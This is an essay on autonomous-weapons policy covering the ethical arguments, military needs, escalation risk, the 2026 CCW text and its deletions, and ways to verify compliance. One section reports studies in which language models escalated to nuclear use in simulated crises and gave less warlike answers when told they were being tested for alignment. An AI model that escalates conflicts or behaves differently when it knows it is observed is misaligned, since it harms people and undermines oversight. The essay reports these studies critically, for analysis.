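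Accepting the argument could also mean that more civilians die. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60. Heyns considered this kind of case and still rejected autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks saving 40 lives matters more than how the other 60 people die will disagree with him, and better data on accuracy would not resolve the disagreement.

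### Would machines obey the law better?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended autonomous weapons, under certain conditions, because they might save lives. As Heyns summarises the case, soldiers make mistakes and commit atrocities out of fear, fatigue and revenge, which machines do not feel. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to survive. A robot could move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. That would respect the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, and it could save many lives. Heyns took this argument seriously because he considered human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low".

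Emotion explains only some civilian deaths, however. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter. A machine would apply such a rule more consistently than a reluctant pilot would. Heyns also worried that forces would set their machines to use as much violence as the law allows, killing people whom soldiers now choose to spare. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons too often rests on idealised accounts, and that these weapons make killing more routine for those who order it and so weaken their moral restraint.

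Arkin's case also has a gap that matters for policy. The robot in the example can afford to wait because no soldier is standing in its place. A remotely operated robot has the same advantage, and its operator can still decide whether to shoot. Freedom from fear is therefore mostly an argument for keeping soldiers at a distance. To show that autonomy itself helps, researchers would have to compare four arrangements on the same scenes:

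- soldiers on the spot;
- remote operators;
- remote operators whose software warns them about civilians and can block a shot;
- weapons that select and engage by themselves.

Autonomy would have to beat the third arrangement, not just the first.

In its paper for the November 2026 conference in Geneva, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States claims that state practice already shows how "autonomous functions" can reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible, but such functions include precise guidance and automatic aborts. These also work in a weapon whose operator picks the target, so evidence that they help is not evidence that automatic target selection does.

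Writers also disagree about how good a machine would have to be. Some would accept one that matches the average soldier. Heyns wanted closer scrutiny, partly because soldiers are usually judged by other soldiers, who tend to sympathise with them. A machine held to the same standard would benefit from that leniency. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which he cites, goes further and would allow new weapons technology only if it strengthens protection of the right to life.

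Arkin's argument gives armed forces a good reason to build software that warns and blocks. It could justify autonomy where no operator can take part, but only after tests that nobody has yet published.

### Do armed forces need them?

Supporters of autonomous weapons give three military reasons for them: some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond, jamming cuts the link to the operator, and rivals will build such weapons anyway. The strength of these reasons depends on the target.

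#### Defence against missiles

Speed is a very strong argument for automatic fire against a heavy missile attack, and it becomes stronger if rivals build bigger swarms. Jamming matters less, because the operator is usually on the same ship or base and can use a cable. Without automatic fire, the ship may be sunk, and the weapon's target is a missile. These reasons are enough to reject a ban on all autonomous weapons, but they do not justify leaving the automatic mode on all the time, as the Patriot crews' mistakes over Iraq showed.

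#### Attacks on people

The need to react quickly rarely justifies a gun that chooses human targets by itself, because people move slowly. Someone walking towards a guard post at 5 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 500 metres, which gives an operator time to look, ask a colleague and shout a warning.

Jamming is a better reason, because a drone that loses its link behind enemy lines may be useless unless it can continue alone. But a pilot can lock the drone onto a target before the link fails, and both armies in Ukraine fly drones on long fibre-optic cables that radio jamming does not affect. The cables limit range, and a locked drone cannot search for anyone new, so a ban on autonomous attacks against people would be a real military disadvantage. The disadvantage would be smaller if forces could still send autonomous munitions against launchers and radars. Jamming also stops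 a commander from calling off an attack when fighters surrender.

The natural defence against drones that hunt soldiers is a weapon that shoots down drones, which targets machines rather than people, so a rival's adoption of such drones does not show that a force needs them too. A rival could still gain an advantage in attack by breaking a ban. Cheating would be hard to detect because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a munition waits for an operator's approval, and engineers can remove that step with a software update.

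This is probably the best military argument against a treaty, but existing law has a similar problem. The rule on proportionality depends on what a commander expected before an attack, which inspectors cannot verify. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and such lasers have not become common weapons. A ban that nobody can fully verify may still affect what companies sell, what officers train for and what governments admit to using.

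Some of the dispute is about what makes a country secure. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell describes two views. Some people think security depends on having the latest weapons and would adapt legal norms to them, while others think it depends on firm respect for law. O'Connell and others who hold the second view would accept some military disadvantage to keep a rule intact.

### Could they start or widen a war?

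Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with automated defences. A drone from the first fleet drifts off course, and the second fleet's software jams it. The first fleet's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer. The second fleet's guns fire back. All this could happen in less than a minute, without either government deciding to fight.

Asaro compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* also includes failures that spread "at machine speed" in its list of military concerns. Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent body has authority over two enemies, so each would have to build in its own pause and trust the other to do the same.

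Asaro also worries that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. That could happen, but remotely piloted drones carry the same risk. A country may also be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

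The main danger comes from two autonomous systems that can fire on each other, even if both are purely defensive. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would therefore do little to reduce it. Limiting where and when forces may use automatic modes would help more, as would requiring a delay before automatic return fire wherever a ship can survive the delay.

### What simulated crises show about language models

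In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of invented nuclear powers. In each of 329 turns, both players secretly chose from a list of 30 actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a rule that sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one had escalated a lesser nuclear action chosen by GPT-5.2.

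*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look very different. In its crisis scenarios, each of the eight models tested chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The researchers gave the models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers.

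Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in Payne's study and single answers in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The design of the games probably explains much of the rest. Payne's models had an opponent and a game to win, and some faced a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, may also have raised the 95% figure.

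Small changes in wording also have large effects:

- Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Over 12,800 judgements, one added sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3.
- Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had one small model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Telling it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, over ten runs. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, careless wording might also increase it.
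- Even identical questions produced different answers. Jensen and colleagues asked everything five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts.

None of this shows how armed forces would act. A real leader has advisers, allies and weeks of earlier diplomacy, and fears dying in the war. Most of these studies also lack a human comparison group that played the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, notes this in its limitations section and warns that its results do not capture "real political psychology". *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, because its models received the same briefings and options as human participants in training exercises.

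The studies also have little relevance to autonomous weapons, because the software in a munition recognises vehicles and does not make foreign policy decisions. They are more relevant to headquarters staff who ask a chatbot for options, a practice that a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent. Those staff should at least ask each question more than once and vary the wording.

### Cheap copies, armed groups and repression

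Anyone who has recognition software can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a nuclear weapon needs scarce material. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR that "individuals, nonstate actors, criminal groups" can easily buy or even build autonomous weapons.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably slow their spread to criminals and armed groups without stopping it. Opponents are right that criminals would ignore a ban, but it could limit the weapons they can get. Armed groups often take weapons from state arsenals, so if states held fewer cheap munitions that can find and attack people on their own, there would be fewer to steal or resell. These groups could still adapt commercial drones and the recognition software that rescue teams use, and a treaty is unlikely to ban either.

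Governments could use autonomous weapons to repress their own people. Asaro's principle also covers policing, crowd control, borders and prisons. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs people willing to do it, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. An autonomous weapon would carry out such an order. Human Rights Watch adds that biased training data could make these weapons discriminate against some groups of people.

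The repression argument supports a ban on weapons that target people, but the convention that states are negotiating under covers only armed conflict. A new protocol would not bind police in peacetime, so states would need human rights law, national law or another treaty to restrict police use.

### Three policies and the premises behind them

The scope of a full ban on autonomous weapons depends on how they are defined. *Robots and Respect* notes that a minimal definition covers any weapon that performs some significant operation without direct human oversight, while the most demanding definition requires the weapon to be a moral agent with free will. A ban using the minimal definition would cover many guided missiles, but a ban using the most demanding one would cover no existing weapon.

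The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit those that target people "whether by design or in practice" and those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Campaigners have also moved in this direction. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes how the main campaign shifted from demanding a ban to demanding meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, now asks for a protocol that prohibits certain systems and regulates others.

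The third policy keeps existing law and adds non-binding guidance. Its American supporters argue that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or to cause excessive injury, the convention's usual grounds for restricting a weapon.

| Premise | Policy it supports |
|---|---|
| A person must judge every single use of lethal force | Full ban |
| A person must judge before a weapon kills someone it has selected, but shooting at missiles is different | Two-tier, with a ban on targeting people |
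| Some defences must fire before anyone can decide | Two-tier or existing law |
| Autonomous weapons will spare more civilians than people with good software | Existing law with guidance |
| States will cheat, and a ban that nobody can verify is worse than none | Existing law with guidance |
| General rules leave careful commanders unsure what is allowed | Two-tier, or guidance with specific limits |
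| Cheap weapons that hunt people will spread and serve repression | Two-tier, plus rules for police |

These arguments best support the two-tier approach. A full ban fails because it would prohibit autonomous missile defence, and a ban that exempted those weapons would in effect be a two-tier rule. Existing law with guidance would be the better choice if tests showed a large humanitarian benefit from autonomy itself, or if a treaty would bind only countries that were never going to build such weapons. The possible gap in responsibility for unforeseeable errors does little to change this conclusion, because careful limits on use reduce the gap and compensation can cover some of what remains.

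The hardest part of a two-tier treaty would be drawing the line between banned and regulated weapons. The orchard munition searches for launchers, but each launcher has a crew of three. If "in practice" covers any weapon whose strikes regularly kill people, the munition is illegal, and so are most autonomous attacks on vehicles. If it covers only weapons that detect people, the munition is legal within limits on time and area, and the crew has no more protection than before. Negotiators could reasonably choose the narrower reading for vehicles that are military by nature, and the wider one for cars and lorries that civilians also drive.

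## What have states agreed, and what did they leave open?

States have agreed to spend two more years working out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but have not decided whether it will be legally binding. They have a working description of these weapons and accept that people must exercise control and judgement over them. They have not agreed to prohibit any weapon that the law of war already allows. States removed several specific limits from the draft shortly before adopting it in September 2026, because a few governments insisted.

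### Twelve years of talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and experts first met informally in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any of them can attend. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for using them, but the principles don't define autonomous weapons or prohibit anything.

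Supporters of a treaty hoped for more from the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia, the United States and others resisted, and that the conference sent the subject back to the experts. The United States preferred a non-binding text clarifying what the law requires. Switzerland, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes.

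Those supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Project Ploughshares' *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* described the first vote, in 2023, as a sign that governments increasingly saw a need for rules. In the full assembly, 152 states voted for that resolution and four voted against, including Russia and India. A second resolution, in December 2024, called for informal talks in New York the next year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). It won 166 votes, but according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, states that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva got the talks limited to two days.

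In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted against it, though it had not opposed the two earlier resolutions. In October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution, which called for negotiations. None of these votes obliges any state to negotiate, but they show that few states are opposed.

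### The text of September 2026

The experts' mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). An element here is a paragraph that a future treaty or set of guidelines could use. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

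The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement before the text was public. The chair and many delegations have since described the text in recorded meetings, especially in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory session held the following week. Software transcribed the meetings, so individual words may be wrong. The table compares those descriptions with the draft that the GGE on LAWS had reached in December 2025.

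| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted text, as delegations describe it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as such a weapon | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks | Similar, but with the words "is capable of" and a separate sentence on specific groups of targets |
| Prohibited use | Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply; no separate ban on unpredictable ones |
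| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | No such paragraph |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control, with a list of measures | Control and human judgement, with fewer measures |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot change its mission significantly without a person | No such rule |
| Legal review | New weapons and significant modifications | New weapons; the rule on modifications is gone |
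| Responsibility | Stays with people and states | Stays with people and states, with little on how to apply this |

#### What "select" includes

Delegations argued over single words because a definition determines which weapons any later rule will cover. Sari (2026), a legal paper, traces a dispute in the group between narrow and inclusive readings of "identification" and "selection".

The crew of the munition over the orchard chose the model of launcher to attack, the search area and the time limit, and the software chose one of the six launchers. The munition falls outside the definition if to "select" a target means to decide what kind of thing to attack, which the crew did, but inside it if the word means to settle on a particular object, which the software did. Sari adds that people and software narrow down the possible targets in stages, so neither identifying nor selecting is fully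 automatic even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. A definition that required the machine to do all of both would therefore cover nothing. Sari prefers to look at how operator and system divide the work.

In den Bosch settled most of this on the record a few hours before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the definition still covers the system. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction. The definition therefore covers the orchard munition.

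The words "is capable of" widen the definition. The chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function, and that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them. The airfield battery therefore counts even while its crew approves every shot, because it has a mode in which it fires on its own. This seems right, since a crew can switch modes in a moment. The definition also covers Aegis and Patriot, though meeting it does not make a weapon illegal.

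These explanations are in the meeting's record but apparently not in the definition itself. Colombia and Ireland want later work to build on them, but a government that dislikes them could argue that it adopted only the text.

#### The missing prohibitions

States could not agree on the wording of the draft paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In the 3 September transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" would have made an existing duty look optional. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

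More was cut from the text over the next day and a half. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for the removal of references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil told the preparatory session that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version, but none of those words appears in the December draft, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that participants complained about their absence in January. Ireland says that they were in the chair's version of 5 June, and Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability on 3 September. They seem to have been restored in the first half of 2026 and removed again at the very end.

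The remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects. This is weaker than requiring predictability, because a crew may understand that its weapon is unpredictable.

Delegations that accepted the same text describe its prohibitions differently. France told the preparatory session that the text contains "clear prohibitions" and keeps the two-tier approach, whereas Brazil called the language diluted and Cuba said the prohibitions had gone. The ICRC found a structure of prohibitions and restrictions but said the text mostly recalls general rules. Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog, also concludes that it does little more than repeat existing law. That looks correct for the prohibitions, since using a weapon that cannot be used lawfully was already unlawful.

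#### Control, and who answers for it

The principle of human control survived better. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Articles of War, 2026) reports that in March 2026 several states still wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate" judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. Delegates describing the adopted text mentioned only "control and human judgment", which suggests that "context-appropriate" was dropped. Italy said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control presumably includes a commander who sets limits before launch and cannot intervene afterwards, so the text probably permits the orchard munition.

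The group dropped a rule against systems changing their own missions late in the negotiations. On the evening of 4 September, Turkey was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters. A week later, France and Norway listed limits on changing those parameters among the things missing from the text. The text also omits reviews of modified weapons, which the United States counted among the issues that needed more time. For weapons that engineers retrain often, those two rules would have mattered more than most of what the group kept.

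The text still states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but this principle is hard to apply without traceability. If a munition hits a bus and neither the weapon nor its control station has kept a record, investigators may be unable to tell whether the officer set a reckless search area or chose the area carefully and the software failed. The chair had also shortened a paragraph on accountability to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

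#### Turkey's reservations

Turkey joined the consensus on conditions that it asked the secretariat to publish. It reads the legal reviews, and every other "must" in the text, as restating only duties that a state already has. It does not read the text as a step towards a treaty or as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Panama, worried about the opposite danger, insisted that nobody may use these non-binding elements to weaken existing law, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Both countries can cite the same document in support of their positions, which suggests that it leaves much unsettled.

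### What the November conference decided

By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, up from 42 a year earlier. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the joint statement by those 42. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of the 76 as parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

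The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but noted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how parties carry out the existing convention.

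#### "Elaborate" and "negotiate"

The conference's president told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties chose another. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on Swiss radio and television, gives it as "develop". Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to formulate elements of an instrument, but now they are to produce the instrument itself. This is a real advance, because a finished text has to resolve contradictions and gaps that a list of elements can leave.

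A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate named a convention from the start, whereas the CCW's does not, so a government can work on the CCW text in good faith for two years while intending all along that it should be voluntary.

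Agreeing to "negotiate" does not guarantee a result either. CCW parties agreed in December 2002 to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions and had a binding protocol within a year. They agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2007 but gave up in 2011. The difference was whether the main military powers wanted an agreement.

#### The consensus rule

Decisions in the CCW need consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block them. Articles of War's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* calls this an effective veto and attributes the slow pace to it. A state does not have to join a protocol that others adopt, so it can block rules that would never have bound it. Defenders of consensus say that it keeps the countries with these weapons in the negotiations. The September text shows that consensus can produce agreement, but reaching it meant deleting provisions that had, by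 most accounts, wide support.

### Where governments stand

The United States holds that existing law is enough, but in September it asked for further work under a multi-year mandate, with more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about their own practice, which it said would inform "the elaboration of an instrument". The November outcome is fairly close to what it requested.

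Russia told the same session that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It wants the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and each state to choose its own methods of human control.

China's position is harder to classify. In September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In a 2022 paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover practically nothing now in use. It would not cover the orchard munition, for example, because that weapon does not learn. According to the Articles of War post on China, its approach preserves a "rhetorical commitment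 to human control" and leaves ample room for interpretation.

India wants deliberation to continue in the CCW, opposes parallel talks elsewhere and does not want rules that stigmatise new technology. Israel said the September text does not prejudge the nature of any outcome and that others should view it that way. Ukraine has reason to be cautious because it depends on drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link. It appears to have abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution.

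Treaty supporters also differ among themselves. Austria and Ireland rejected another round of discussion outright, while France preferred negotiations but said it would accept any mandate that could win consensus. Switzerland and Norway would combine binding rules with voluntary guidance. Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, warned that a treaty without the states that build these weapons "would then hardly be considered effective".

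### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC has the most specific plan. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it would ban those that target people. For the rest it would set limits:

- targets that are military by nature;
- a restricted area, duration and number of strikes;
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
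- supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

A gun that picks out people at a guard post would be illegal. The airfield battery could stay if its unattended mode were removed. The orchard munition would break two rules, because a public road runs beside the target and nobody can call the weapon back.

The limits are strict enough that military powers will resist them. The ban on unpredictable weapons also needs a threshold, which nobody has yet written down. One candidate is whether trained operators can predict what the weapon will do in situations new to them. The ICRC told the preparatory session that the missing bans "can and should be resolved" during negotiations and are no reason to delay the talks.

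### Voluntary agreements

Three other efforts are less demanding and have moved faster. The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. These states promise, among other things, legal reviews, realistic testing, training against automation bias, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Besides autonomous weapons, the declaration covers decision support, which the CCW talks mostly leave out. It has no monitoring mechanism, and Russia and China have not endorsed it.

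Also in 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries backed the "blueprint for action" from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of some 85 countries signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China signed. The politics that slow treaties down evidently affect voluntary texts too.

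In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence statement did not define control or include a way to check compliance. They did not mention the systems used to warn a president of an attack, where a software error could matter just as much. Still, this is a rare case of the two countries accepting the same limit on military AI.

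### A treaty outside the CCW

If the experts fail again in 2028, supporters have other options. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, and 70 of the 128 parties is a majority. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the original convention, by consensus, so any one state may still be able to block it.

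The General Assembly offers a way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that needed consensus. Its supporters took the text to the assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. If one or two states blocked a draft on autonomous weapons in 2028, its supporters could do the same. The new mandate therefore has some value even to people who expect a veto, since it should leave them with a finished text to take to the assembly.

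Campaigners' favorite precedent is the landmine ban. In 1996 CCW parties tightened their rules on mines without banning them. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban on their own, and 122 signed it in December 1997. Stern reports that after the failed conference of 2021, campaigners wanted to try this approach again, with willing states agreeing first and then pressing the others.

The mine treaty is only a partly encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, though the treaty probably made mines harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have left it because they think they may need mines. Armies in the 1990s could also give up mines without losing much, whereas they now see autonomy as a growing advantage. And some supporters of negotiations want to stay in Geneva.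 South Africa, for example, warned in September against moving the talks outside the convention.

Outside the CCW, supporters could restore the provisions they gave up for consensus, including the ban on targeting people, and could cover police as well as armies. The resulting text would be stronger but would bind fewer of the countries that matter. It would be worth pursuing if the CCW only restates the law again, but probably not before then, because a rival process now would give reluctant states an excuse to stop working within the CCW.

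### Checking compliance when the feature is software

Outsiders cannot see whether a weapon's software includes an approval step, so a treaty would need other checks. Reading the source code would help, but Turkey has already ruled out sharing its own, and other exporters are likely to do the same. Even if a state shared its code, it would have to prove that its weapons run that code.

Cryptography can solve the second problem. A state could deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single line. An inspector could then pick a munition at random and compare its software's fingerprint with the deposited one, without seeing the code. If the two match, the software is the approved version, provided the inspector can trust the reading device and the chip. Somebody would still have to test whether that version complies with the rules,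 because the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the software does. The state would also have to deposit a new fingerprint for every update.

Some evidence of autonomy is physical. A munition that searches an area for forty minutes with no radio or cable must be choosing its own targets, because no operator can reach it. The presence of a radio doesn't show whether a drone or its operator chooses the targets. Investigators can also examine wreckage, as Ukraine did with the Russian V2U, or watch whether drones keep finding new targets under heavy jamming. This evidence fits the September definition well because it shows what a weapon can do.

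Records of use may be the most practical way to check compliance. Suppose a treaty required an operator to approve each attack on a person, and the control station had to log each approval. If inspectors drew 50 attacks at random from a large file in which 5% lacked approval, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95^50). If only 1% lacked approval, the chance would drop to about 39%. Random checks can expose frequent violations but will often miss occasional ones.

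They also depend on the log being complete. A force that wanted to hide autonomous attacks would leave them out, so inspectors would need to compare the log with something the force does not control, such as wreckage, satellite pictures or the number of munitions missing from its stores. The log must be kept at the station, not only in the weapon, because a munition that explodes on its target destroys its records.
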